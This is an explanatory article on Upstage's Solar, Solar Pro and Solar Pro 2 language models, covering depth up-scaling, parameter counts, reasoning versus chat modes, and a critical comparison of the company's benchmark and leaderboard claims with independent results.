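# Sung Kim on Solar Pro and Solar Pro 2 and How They Ranked on Independent Benchmarks

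## Sung Kim, Upstage and the first Solar Pro, 2023 to 2024

The South Korean company Upstage released a preview of Solar Pro, a large language model, in September 2024 and the full version that December. Solar Pro 2 followed in 2025, with 31 billion parameters and the ability to either answer immediately or reason step by step first. Upstage has cited rankings when announcing its models since 2023. In July 2025, its chief executive, Sung Kim, cited Solar Pro 2's place on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as proof that a Korean model stood beside the world's best.

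Kim (Kim Sung-hoon in Korean order, "Hunkim" online) has been a professor of computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology since 2009 and is on leave, according to his Milken Institute biography. From 2017 to 2020 he was the founding head of Clova AI, the AI group at the Korean internet company Naver. He started Upstage in October 2020 with colleagues including Lee Hwalsuk, the chief technology officer, and Park Eun-jung, the chief science officer, according to the company's founding story.

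A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It makes each prediction through a very long calculation using numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. The parameters are arranged in a stack of layers. Text enters the bottom layer as lists of numbers, each layer transforms the lists and passes them up to the next, and the top layer produces the prediction. Adding layers adds parameters, which usually makes a model more capable and always increases the memory it needs.

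Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard ranks models by their average score over several benchmarks, so the order depends on which benchmarks its operator picks. The ranking can also mislead if a model's training data included the questions, which is called contamination.

### Depth up-scaling

Training a large model from nothing costs a great deal. Upstage's method, depth up-scaling, starts from another company's finished model and makes it taller. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, set out the procedure. (The first author is Dahyun Kim, an Upstage researcher. Sung Kim is the last author, as Sunghun Kim.) They took the 32-layer Llama 2 design from Meta and filled it with the trained parameters of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral. Then they did four things:

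1. They copied the model, which gave them two identical stacks of 32 layers.
2. They removed the last eight layers from one stack and the first eight from the other, leaving layers 1 to 24 and layers 9 to 32.
3. They placed the stack of layers 9 to 32 on top of the stack of layers 1 to 24.
4. They trained the result on more text.

The new model has 48 layers, and layers 9 to 24 of the original appear twice. If the original has *n* layers and *m* are removed from each copy, the new depth is *s* = 2(*n* − *m*), here 2 × (32 − 8) = 48.

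The team removed layers to reduce the mismatch where the two copies join. Training had fitted each layer of Mistral 7B to the output of the layer just below. If the team had stacked two whole copies, layer 32 would have fed layer 1, the largest mismatch possible. With the cut, layer 24 feeds layer 9. The remaining mismatch still made the joined model perform worse than the original at first, which is why step four is necessary. Performance then recovered quickly, which the team credited to the smaller mismatch, but they did not try other cuts. They chose to remove eight layers from each copy mainly because of their hardware, and wrote that they had not established whether eight was the best number.

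The 10.7B in the model's name is its parameter count, which follows from its 48 layers. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimensions of each layer. They imply about 42 million parameters for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, and about 176 million for the feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. Forty-eight layers of about 218 million parameters come to 10.47 billion, and the tables that turn 32,000 vocabulary entries into numbers and back add 0.26 billion, for a total of 10.7 billion. The same calculation with 32 layers gives 7.2 billion, the size of Mistral 7B.

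Another way to enlarge a finished model at the time was to turn it into a mixture of experts, which adds parallel blocks to the layers and a router that picks which blocks to use for each token. A mixture of experts needs specialised software to train and run efficiently, whereas a depth up-scaled model is an ordinary model with more layers and works with ordinary tools.

### SOLAR 10.7B and the leaderboard of 2023

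Upstage unveiled SOLAR 10.7B on 14 December 2023. Daum's *Korean LLM Solar tops ranking of best open source models* reported that it had gone straight to first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At the time, the leaderboard averaged scores from six benchmarks. SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions, scored 74.20, against 73.60 for Alibaba's Qwen 72B and 72.62 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, both several times larger.

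Upstage's headline called SOLAR the "World's Top Pre-trained LLM", a loose use of "pre-trained", which normally describes a model before any tuning. Before tuning, SOLAR averaged 66.04, below the untuned Mixtral (68.42) and Llama 2 70B (67.87) but above Mistral 7B (60.97). Up-scaling and further training together therefore added about five points, and the tuning stages added another eight. It is unclear how much of the five points came from the extra layers and how much from the extra text, because the team's ablation studies, which left out one ingredient at a time, covered only tuning.

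SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct's 0.6-point lead over Qwen 72B came from particular tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, SOLAR scored 71.43 and Qwen 60.19. On MMLU, which tests knowledge across dozens of academic subjects, Qwen led by 77.37 to 66.21. Alignment tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, contributed a lot to this pattern. In one experiment by Dahyun Kim and colleagues, it raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.93 to 72.04 and the six-test average by three points, but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 64.14 to 58.83. The Qwen model in the comparison had no such tuning, so SOLAR's small lead is weak evidence that its underlying model was better.

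Contamination was a concern on the leaderboard that winter. On its *SOLAR 10.7B Instruct v1.0* model page, Upstage acknowledged problems with some other entries and published the results of a contamination test that its own model had passed.

Later measurements were less favorable. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) includes a table of Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct scored 1062, behind Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct at 1114 and even a tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral at 1072. The same table has results on six harder benchmarks, the set that Hugging Face adopted for its leaderboard in mid-2024, and SOLAR trailed Mixtral on four of them.

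### Solar Pro, September to December 2024

Upstage (2024) announced the Solar Pro preview on 11 September 2024. It had 22 billion parameters, about twice as many as SOLAR 10.7B, which the company by then sold as Solar Mini. Anyone could download the weights (the trained parameters) and use them commercially under the MIT licence. The preview worked only in English. Its context window, the amount of text it could handle at one time, was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words.

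Like SOLAR before it, the first Solar Pro was a Korean extension of a foreign company's model, this time an American one. On the model card, the documentation page for the weights, Upstage wrote that it had scaled up Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium with "an enhanced version" of depth up-scaling, but it did not describe the enhancement there. The configuration file on Hugging Face lists 64 layers, and its dimensions imply about 341 million parameters per layer. If Phi-3-medium's layers are the same size, it has about 40 of them, and the 2023 recipe with eight layers cut from each copy would give exactly 2 × (40 − 8) = 64.

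Upstage aimed Solar Pro at customers who run language models on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its 22 billion parameters take up 44 gigabytes, which leaves room for the working data. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of these GPUs.

Upstage released the full version on 4 December 2024 through Amazon's cloud services. In an announcement published by Amazon (2024), Upstage said it had trained Solar Pro on English and Korean texts from the 1 Trillion Token Club, an alliance it had founded to gather data for Korean models. AWS Marketplace's *Solar Pro*, a listing for a compressed edition, advertises Korean, English and Japanese, along with better handling of tables and web pages. Unlike the preview, this edition accepts system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives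 a model before a conversation starts, but it kept the 4,096-token limit. The standard edition's limit was apparently about 32,000 tokens, since Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Unveils Preview of "Solar Pro 2" with Enhanced Korean Language Performance* described the successor's 64,000 as double the earlier limit. In its Hugging Face collection, *Solar Pro* (2024), Upstage posted the preview's weights, but for the full version it posted only the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.

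Depth up-scaling makes a small model bigger, but the announcement also described it as a way of "significantly reducing" a model's size, and said that without it Solar Pro would have had to be nearly four times larger for the same results. Upstage could fairly argue that the enlarged model matched much larger ones, a claim that benchmarks can test.

### "The most intelligent LLM that runs on a single GPU"

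Kim made this claim for Solar Pro in the September press release. Upstage's launch post gave it a narrower footing. There Upstage compared open models by the memory they need and reported that the preview led those that fit on one GPU in "intelligence and instruction-following", with one benchmark for each: MMLU-Pro for intelligence and IFEval for following instructions. The model card has eleven benchmarks, all of which Upstage ran itself. These are its figures for the preview, the Microsoft model it grew from, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B:

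| Benchmark | What it tests | Solar Pro Preview (22B) | Phi-3-medium (14B) | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 79.14 | 78.02 | 76.13 | 82.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 52.11 | 47.51 | 45.68 | 53.01 |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions | 84.37 | 64.37 | 75.36 | 84.13 |
| ARC-C | School science | 68.86 | 66.55 | 74.06 | 70.39 |
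| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 36.38 | 35.78 | 36.38 | 41.06 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 86.36 | 85.68 | 86.02 | 86.42 |
| EQ-Bench | Reading emotions | 77.91 | 76.78 | 80.32 | 82.52 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning puzzles | 67.31 | 63.09 | 64.88 | 69.54 |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 45.85 | 42.28 | 45.67 | 47.22 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 89.69 | 84.76 | 62.85 | 92.12 |
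| MBPP | Short Python programs | 61.59 | 60.27 | 63.08 | 65.51 |

The preview scored higher than Phi-3-medium on every test, but the gains were very uneven. It gained 20 points on IFEval and less than five on every other test, including 4.6 on MMLU-Pro and about one or less on MMLU and GPQA. Eight billion more parameters and Upstage's training had improved instruction following far more than knowledge.

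Gemma 2 27B was the most serious rival in the table that also fitted on one 80-gigabyte chip. The preview won seven tests, tied on GPQA and lost three, including ARC-C by more than five points. Two of the wins, on HellaSwag and MuSR, were by less than half a point. The largest win, on GSM8K, may partly reflect the scoring, because Upstage counted only answers in a strict format, and a model that phrased its answers differently would have lost marks for correct arithmetic. Gemma scored 62.85 on that test, below even the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 75.97.

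Llama 3.1 70B trailed the preview only on IFEval, by 0.24 points. It led on the other ten tests, narrowly on HellaSwag and by more than four points on GPQA and EQ-Bench. Upstage's word "comparable" is fair for most of the tests. Kim's wording excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it would not fit on one GPU, but only the uncompressed model is too large. Storing each parameter in half a byte shrinks it to about 35 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and Upstage noted in the launch post that such compression lets larger models run on single GPUs. Upstage published no comparison with a compressed 70-billion-parameter model.

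Kim's claim therefore holds for the two tests Upstage chose and the uncompressed models it tested. On the wider table, the preview performed best overall in its size class, but Gemma was close behind and scored higher on some tests.

### Leaderboards run by others

In the December announcement, Upstage said that the preview had topped the Open LLM Leaderboard among models under 70 billion parameters. *Adding Evaluation Results*, an edit to the model card proposed by Hugging Face user CombinHorizon, lists the leaderboard's own measurements, with an average of 39.61 and scores of 84.16 on IFEval and 47.48 on MMLU-Pro. The average looks low partly because Hugging Face had rescaled multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. Undoing that for MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, gives about 52.7, close to the 52.11 on Upstage's card. The leaderboard's measurements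 therefore support the scores Upstage reported, but they don't confirm the rank.

Upstage also said the preview had beaten every open model from the major technology companies on a ranking by Predibase, an American firm that sells fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular job. In a later version of that ranking, *The Fine-tuning Leaderboard*, the preview is second, with an average of 0.798 over 30 tasks after fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B is first with 0.810, but Meta released it two days after Upstage's announcement. Solar Mini, which is half the size of the preview, averaged 0.781.

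Before fine-tuning, the preview scored only 0.382, well below Solar Mini's 0.543 and also below a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The scores before fine-tuning probably reflect answer format as much as ability, since OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 0.236. Predibase also had a commercial reason to like the result, since its *Solar LLM* had promoted fine-tuned versions of Upstage's earlier model as better than GPT-4.

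## Solar Pro 2 and its two modes, May to July 2025

Upstage released a preview of Solar Pro 2 on 20 May 2025 and the finished model in July. Upstage's *Introducing Solar Pro 2* (2025) is dated 10 July, while Artificial Analysis lists 9 July, perhaps because of the time difference with Korea. The model has 31 billion parameters, up from 22 billion in the first Solar Pro. It was Upstage's first hybrid model, meaning that a single set of parameters offers both a chat mode, for immediate answers, and a reasoning mode.

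### Size, access and training

Upstage offered both versions through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on the provider's computers and receive a reply. The preview was free. Upstage did not release the weights, as with the full version of the first Solar Pro. It also sells a packaged copy through a listing on Amazon's store, AWS Marketplace's *Solar Pro 2*, for customers to run on machines they rent from Amazon. The software costs $12 an hour on the fastest machine listed, plus Amazon's charge for the machine.

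Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 2 (Preview)* lists the preview's size as 30.9 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 62 gigabytes. It still fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, but it leaves only 18 gigabytes for working data, compared with 36 for the first Solar Pro. Working data grows with the length of the text, and Solar Pro 2 has twice the first model's context window. The preview's window was 64,000 tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 2* lists 66,000 for the release, or about 98 pages. The two figures are probably the same number rounded differently, since the model directory Sulat gives 65,536 (64 × 1,024).

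An improved tokenizer also split Korean text and documents into up to 30% fewer tokens, Asia Business Daily reported. At the full 30%, the doubled context window would hold nearly three times as much text as before (2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9). Fewer tokens also make replies faster and cheaper.

Upstage disclosed little about how it made Solar Pro 2. It credited high-quality Korean training data for the preview's Korean scores. In July it wrote that the model "builds on the foundation of its predecessor" and showed what the company could do with "entirely" homegrown technology. Upstage did not say in its launch texts which weights it started from, whether it used depth up-scaling again, how much text it trained on or how it trained the reasoning mode. If "foundation" means the old model's weights, the claim of entirely homegrown technology is hard to defend, because Upstage had built those weights up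 from Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. Upstage may have meant only that one product succeeded the other. Outsiders cannot check by counting layers, as they could for the first Solar Pro preview, because the weights are closed.

### What changes in reasoning mode

A developer chooses the mode with a setting in the API request. LlamaIndex's *Upstage*, the documentation for software that connects applications to Upstage's models, calls the setting `reasoning_effort` and lists its values as low, medium and high. The software omits the setting unless the developer specifies a value. Upstage's sample request on AWS Marketplace also omits it, so it presumably runs in chat mode.

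Upstage advertised two modes, so the three values must map onto those two. In *Reasoning off feature?*, the Hugging Face user hell0ks says "low" was meant to turn reasoning off in Solar Open, a later Upstage model. The prompt template did this by adding end markers, apparently so that the model would treat its reasoning as finished and answer directly. Solar Pro 2's switch may work the same way.

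Both modes use the same parameters and the same amount of computation per token, roughly 62 billion arithmetic operations, or two per parameter. They differ in how many tokens the model writes before it answers. In reasoning mode, it first writes a draft, and each token of the draft becomes input for the tokens after it. This lets the model keep intermediate results, compare them with the question and change its approach. Chat mode skips the long draft, though its replies can still include some working.

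As an invented illustration, suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. In chat mode, a model might immediately answer 467. That is the count of numbers divisible by 3 or 5 including those divisible by both, a more familiar quantity and the wrong one. In reasoning mode, the draft might run:

1. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, which makes 533.
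2. The 66 multiples of 15 are in both groups, so 533 counts them twice.
3. Subtracting 66 gives 467, but this still counts each multiple of 15 once, and the question excludes them.
4. Subtracting 66 again gives 401.

The user then gets the right answer, 401, after a draft of perhaps a hundred tokens.

A model has to learn to use a draft written before its answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark based on South Korea's college entrance exam, includes the preview of the first Solar Pro, which had no reasoning mode. The preview scored 2.4 when it answered in 5 tokens on average, and 0.0 when the researchers had it write more first and it used 686 tokens. It officially supported only English, which may have contributed to both scores. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training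 reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. DeepSeek described a recipe for this method when it released its R1 model, as Raschka recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. That was a few months before the Solar Pro 2 preview, but Upstage did not say in its launch texts whether it used the method.

Reasoning can make an answer much slower and more expensive. *KCSAT-ML* has figures for another Korean hybrid, Naver's 14-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X Seed. The model averaged 990 tokens per answer and scored 8.8 with its thinking mode off, compared with 8,646 tokens and a score of 53.7 with it on. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, an average answer would take about 20 seconds with the mode off and nearly three minutes with it on. Customers usually pay for the reasoning text too, even if they never see it, as Dartmouth's *How do I set the degree of "reasoning" when using REASONING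 models?* warns the university's users. The ratio for Solar Pro 2 may be different, since it depends on how much reasoning text each model has learned to write.

### Scores in each mode

Artificial Analysis tested the two modes separately. The table gives its results as reproduced in Design for Online's *Solar Pro 2 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) and *Solar Pro 2 (Reasoning)* (2026). Design for Online credits both Hugging Face and Artificial Analysis for its benchmark data, but its main reasoning-mode scores match the rounded figures in Opper's *Solar Pro 2*, which credits only Artificial Analysis.

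| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat mode (%) | Reasoning mode (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30.0 | 61.3 | +31.3 |
| AIME, earlier edition | Competition mathematics | 40.7 | 69.0 | +28.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 42.4 | 61.6 | +19.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 68.7 | +12.6 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics, mostly easier than AIME | 88.9 | 96.7 | +7.8 |
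| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 75.0 | 80.5 | +5.5 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 24.8 | 30.2 | +5.4 |
| IFBench | Obeying precise instructions | 33.7 | 37.1 | +3.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 3.8 | 7.0 | +3.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Computer tasks at a command line | 4.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| τ²-Bench | Simulated technical support | 31.9 | 28.1 | −3.8 |

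Reasoning mode helped most in mathematics. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the model solved about 18, up from 9 in chat mode. Its MATH-500 score rose by less than eight points because chat mode had already solved most of the problems, but reasoning mode eliminated 70% of the remaining errors. It eliminated 45% of the errors on AIME 2025, 29% on GPQA Diamond and 22% on MMLU-Pro.

The form of the problems explains much of this. An AIME problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it apart from standard techniques, but one slip in any step spoils the result. Writing the steps down makes slips less likely and gives the model a chance to catch them. Guessing hardly helps because, as Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* explains, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and many of its questions depend on knowing a fact, which a longer draft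 will not supply if the model never learned it. Mathematics also suits training with verifiable rewards, since a program can easily check a number.

GPQA Diamond falls in between, because its questions need both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Artificial Analysis cites 65% as the accuracy of experts with PhDs, so the switch raised Solar Pro 2 from below that level to slightly above it.

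The 2025 AIME took place in February, and Sulat lists March 2025 as the end of the model's training data, so contamination could have raised the mathematics scores in both modes. But it probably doesn't explain the 31-point gap between them, because memorised answers would be available in chat mode too.

Reasoning mode gained most of its advantage over chat mode between the preview and the release. Design for Online's *Solar Pro 2 (Preview) (Non-reasoning)* (2026) lists the May preview at 54.4% on GPQA Diamond in chat mode, and its *Solar Pro 2 (Preview) (Reasoning)* (2026) lists 57.8% in reasoning mode. By the release seven weeks later, chat mode had gained less than two points and reasoning mode almost eleven. Reasoning mode's LiveCodeBench score also rose in that time, from 46.2% to 61.6%. Upstage had evidently improved the model's reasoning much more than its underlying knowledge.

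### What Upstage claimed at launch

Upstage's comparisons became more ambitious between May and July. In May it said the preview had a higher average score than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B on benchmarks such as MMLU and IFEval, and Kim described the model as "on par with 70B models". In July Upstage claimed results comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1, Mistral's Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME and SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Its July press release placed Solar Pro 2 among small language models, while *Solar Pro 2*, its launch post from the same day, called the model "frontier-scale".

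Upstage added that Solar Pro 2 was less than half the size of the four rivals. This is true of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but not of Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion and is smaller than Solar Pro 2. Among the Qwen 3 models, it is true only of the largest, which has 235 billion. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of model. R1 reasons at length before answering, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3.2 answer directly. In the launch post, Upstage attributed Solar Pro 2's mathematics and coding results to reasoning mode. Chat mode would be a fairer comparison with GPT-4o, since the AIME scores show how much reasoning can add. Artificial Analysis's results confirm that Solar Pro 2 was strong in reasoning mode on three of the four tests Upstage named, but they do not include SWE-Bench.

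Upstage's other main claim was that Solar Pro 2 led on the Korean benchmarks Ko-MMLU, Hae-Rae and Ko-IFEval, and did well on Korean legal, financial and medical texts. Ko-MMLU, apparently the test called KMMLU in coverage of the preview, tests knowledge with questions from Korean exams, and Hae-Rae covers Korean language and culture. Outside researchers created both, but Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes Ko-IFEval, a Korean adaptation of the instruction-following test, as an in-house dataset. All the Korean scores at launch came from Upstage, and the tests in Artificial Analysis's results are in English.

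Upstage claimed performance comparable to GPT-4 and Claude 3 on Ko-Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers. Both models were more than a year old by July 2025. OpenAI had released the original GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March 2024. Upstage had already claimed "GPT-4-level performance" for Solar in the December 2024 announcement published by Amazon.

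Kim introduced Solar Pro 2 as one of a new generation of agents that "don't just talk but think, reason, and act". The model acts by using tools. It writes a request, such as a web search, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context for the next step. In Upstage's example, a user asks for a presentation on competitors' recent product launches, and the model searches the web, analyses what it finds and produces a PowerPoint file.

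There was less evidence for this ability than for mathematics. Upstage reported its SWE-Bench result with Agentless, a method that leads the model through fixed steps to find and repair a bug, so the model does not have to decide what to do next. Artificial Analysis's results include two tests that require the model to decide this itself. Solar Pro 2 completed about 30% of the tasks in τ²-Bench and under 5% in Terminal-Bench Hard, and reasoning mode did not help with either. Upstage did not report any safety testing in its press release or launch post.

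## The score of 58 and what Kim said about it, July 2025

On 21 July 2025, eleven days after launching Solar Pro 2, Upstage announced that the model had scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and ranked 12th in the world. Kim said he was pleased to prove that it could "stand shoulder to shoulder with the world's top models", in Asia Business Daily's translation. Solar Pro 2 did score 58 and beat the rivals Upstage named. But it earned that score in reasoning mode, and was close to last among reasoning models, while nearly all of those rivals answered without reasoning first.

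### How the index produced 58

Artificial Analysis used version 2.0 of the index from 11 February to 4 August 2025, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. That version averaged seven tests: three of knowledge and reasoning, two of mathematics and two of coding. All were in English, so Solar Pro 2's ability in Korean did not affect its score.

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so the score is better evidence than the company-run benchmarks behind Kim's claims for the first Solar Pro. It gives every model the same prompts, with no worked examples, and generally counts only first attempts. Under its current rules, a reasoning model may write as much as its developer allows, while other models must stop at 16,384 tokens.

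The company's version history does not list the weights for version 2.0, but the published scores suggest that knowledge and reasoning count for half, mathematics for a quarter and coding for a quarter, with the weight divided equally within each group. The table applies these weights to both modes of Solar Pro 2 and to Grok 4, the model from Elon Musk's xAI that led the index that month. The component scores come from LLMBase's *Solar Pro 2 (Reasoning) vs Grok 4* and, for chat mode, from Design for Online.

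| Test | Weight | Solar Pro 2, reasoning mode | Solar Pro 2, chat mode | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1/6 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1/6 | 68.7 | 56.1 | 87.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1/6 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 23.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 1/8 | 69.0 | 40.7 | 94.3 |
| MATH-500 | 1/8 | 96.7 | 88.9 | 99.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1/8 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 81.9 |
| SciCode | 1/8 | 30.2 | 24.8 | 45.7 |
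| **Weighted average** | | **58.2** | **47.1** | **73.1** |

For reasoning mode, the sum is:

½ × (80.5 + 68.7 + 7.0)/3 + ¼ × (69.0 + 96.7)/2 + ¼ × (61.6 + 30.2)/2 = 26.0 + 20.7 + 11.5 = 58.2

The result matches the published 58, and Grok 4's 73.1 matches its published 73. If all seven tests counted equally, the two models would score 59.1 and 74.2, both about a point too high. The inferred weights are therefore very likely correct.

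The chat mode score of 47.1 is reconstructed from the component scores and is not Artificial Analysis's own figure. It is about six points below OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 53, so Upstage's headline win over GPT-4.1 depended entirely on reasoning mode.

An index score is not a percentage of any one thing. A model that guessed at random would score about 6, because MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and GPQA Diamond questions have four. MATH-500, which most strong models had nearly mastered by then, contributed about 12 of Solar Pro 2's 58 points, while Humanity's Last Exam contributed just over one. The easier tests also made the gap to the leader, Grok 4, look smaller. MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro together account for only 1.3 of the 15 points between the two models, and the other five tests account for the rest. On GPQA Diamond, Solar Pro 2 made about two and a half times as many errors as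 Grok 4.

### The rivals Upstage named

Upstage listed six models that Solar Pro 2 had beaten: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (57.59), Mistral Small (55), GPT-4.1 (53), DeepSeek V3 (53), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (51) and GPT-4o (41). A slightly later version of the chart shows what the list left out. Taewon Kim (2025), a director at South Korea's National Information Society Agency and not the Kim who runs Upstage, reproduced it in a slide presentation that September. The chart appears to date from the end of July, since it includes GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released on 28 July, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. This is the whole chart, sorted by whether each model reasons before it answers:

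| Score | Reasons first | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | Grok 4 | |
| 71 | o3-pro | |
| 70 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini (high) | |
| 69 | Qwen3 235B 2507 | |
| 68 | DeepSeek R1 0528 | |
| 66 | GLM-4.5 | |
| 65 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | |
| 64 | Claude 4 Opus, EXAONE 4.0 32B, Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | |
| 63 | MiniMax M1 80k, Claude 4 Sonnet | |
| 58 | **Solar Pro 2** | Kimi K2 |
| 55 | Magistral Small | |
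| 53 | | DeepSeek V3 0324, GPT-4.1 |
| 51 | | Llama 4 Maverick |
| 43 | | Nova Premier |
| 41 | | GPT-4o (November 2024) |

Every model above Solar Pro 2 was a reasoning model. Of the 16 reasoning models on the chart, it came 15th, ahead of only Magistral Small. Upstage almost certainly meant Magistral Small when it listed "Mistral Small" as a rival, since the score is the same, and it was the only reasoning model among the six rivals Upstage named. With its chat-mode score of 47, Solar Pro 2 would have placed fifth of seven among the non-reasoning models, below Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

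Comparing the models is arguably still reasonable, because a customer who buys Solar Pro 2 gets both modes and GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode. If the customer has a hard mathematics problem and can wait, the 58 is the relevant number. It is less relevant for support chats and other jobs that need an immediate reply.

The lead over Kimi K2 was too small to mean much. Upstage compared its rounded score with a Kimi K2 score given to two decimal places. Using Upstage's unrounded score of 58.2, the lead is about 0.6 points. One of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 is worth about 0.4 points on the index, so the lead amounts to about one and a half problems. Kimi K2 also reached its score without a reasoning phase.

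### Twelfth place and LG's EXAONE 4.0

Solar Pro 2 ranked 12th for only a few days. It is 15th by a count of the bars on the late-July chart, although Taewon Kim put it 14th in the caption. Three of the models above it (Qwen3 235B 2507, GLM-4.5 and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5) came out after Upstage's announcement. Without those three and EXAONE 4.0, Solar Pro 2 would have been 11th, so another model must have been ahead of it on the 21 July chart, perhaps the older Qwen3 that the 2507 version replaced.

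The chart also ranks only the models Artificial Analysis chose to show. It leaves out Solar Pro 2's chat mode, for example. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI*, published on 23 July, nevertheless described Solar Pro 2 as 12th "among all models".

EXAONE 4.0 is the most awkward entry for Upstage because LG AI Research, part of the Korean electronics group LG, released it on 15 July, six days before Upstage announced that Solar Pro 2 was the only Korean frontier model. On 30 July LG announced that EXAONE had scored 64, level with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models* (2025). EXAONE ranked 11th overall and first among Korean models, six points above Solar Pro 2.

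Upstage's claim may still have been true on 21 July, since Artificial Analysis may not yet have tested EXAONE or added it to the chart. But EXAONE was already available to download and scored higher on the measure Upstage was using, so Solar Pro 2 was at most the only Korean model on the chart, not the best Korean model.

Upstage launched Solar Pro 2 five days before LG released EXAONE 4.0, and a preview of Solar Pro 2 had been out since May. In the publicity around LG's release, Asia Business Daily still described EXAONE 4.0 as Korea's first hybrid of a general and a reasoning model.

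### What "frontier" meant

According to the announcement, as Asia Business Daily reported it, Artificial Analysis had "registered" Solar Pro 2 as a frontier model on a platform that selects only the highest-performing models. Upstage seems to have considered a place on the chart a distinction in itself. The next day KoreaTechDesk, an English-language site covering Korean startups, went further and called Solar Pro 2 "Korea's first-ever global AI frontier model".

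The chart is weak support for this. It included Amazon's Nova Premier at 43 and an eight-month-old version of GPT-4o at 41, both far behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis explains in its methodology how it scores models but sets no minimum score for a frontier model. A place on the chart meant that the company had tested a model and considered it worth comparing with the others. That is some recognition for a Korean startup, since most of the other developers on the chart were much larger. But if a frontier model must be among the most capable of its time, a model 15 points behind the leader and 12 behind Google's best models would not qualify.

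Upstage also said it was one of the ten leading developers of frontier models, which was probably true on 21 July. On the late-July chart, Upstage ranks 11th if companies are ordered by their best model, behind xAI, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Anthropic, LG, Nvidia and MiniMax. But Zhipu and LG were apparently not yet on the chart when Upstage made its announcement, and without them Upstage would be ninth. LG ranks eighth by this method, as it does in Daum's *LG’s AI model EXAONE 4.0 ranks 11th globally*, which suggests that Artificial Analysis ranked developers the same way.

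### Size and price

The strongest part of Upstage's case was the model's size. Asia Business Daily reported that Solar Pro 2 had about 15% as many parameters as the major global models. KoreaTechDesk gives the sizes as 31 billion for Solar Pro 2 and 100 to 200 billion for its rivals, so the 15% compares Solar Pro 2 with a model at the top of that range. Asia Business Daily's machine-translated English edition gives 3.1 billion and 10 to 20 billion, which are too small by a factor of ten. Both outlets put Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion parameters, though xAI had not published the model's size.

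Upstage could have made a stronger claim, because Solar Pro 2 was between 3% and 8% of the size of Kimi K2 (about a trillion parameters), DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) and Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion). Even at one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, while Solar Pro 2 needs only one.

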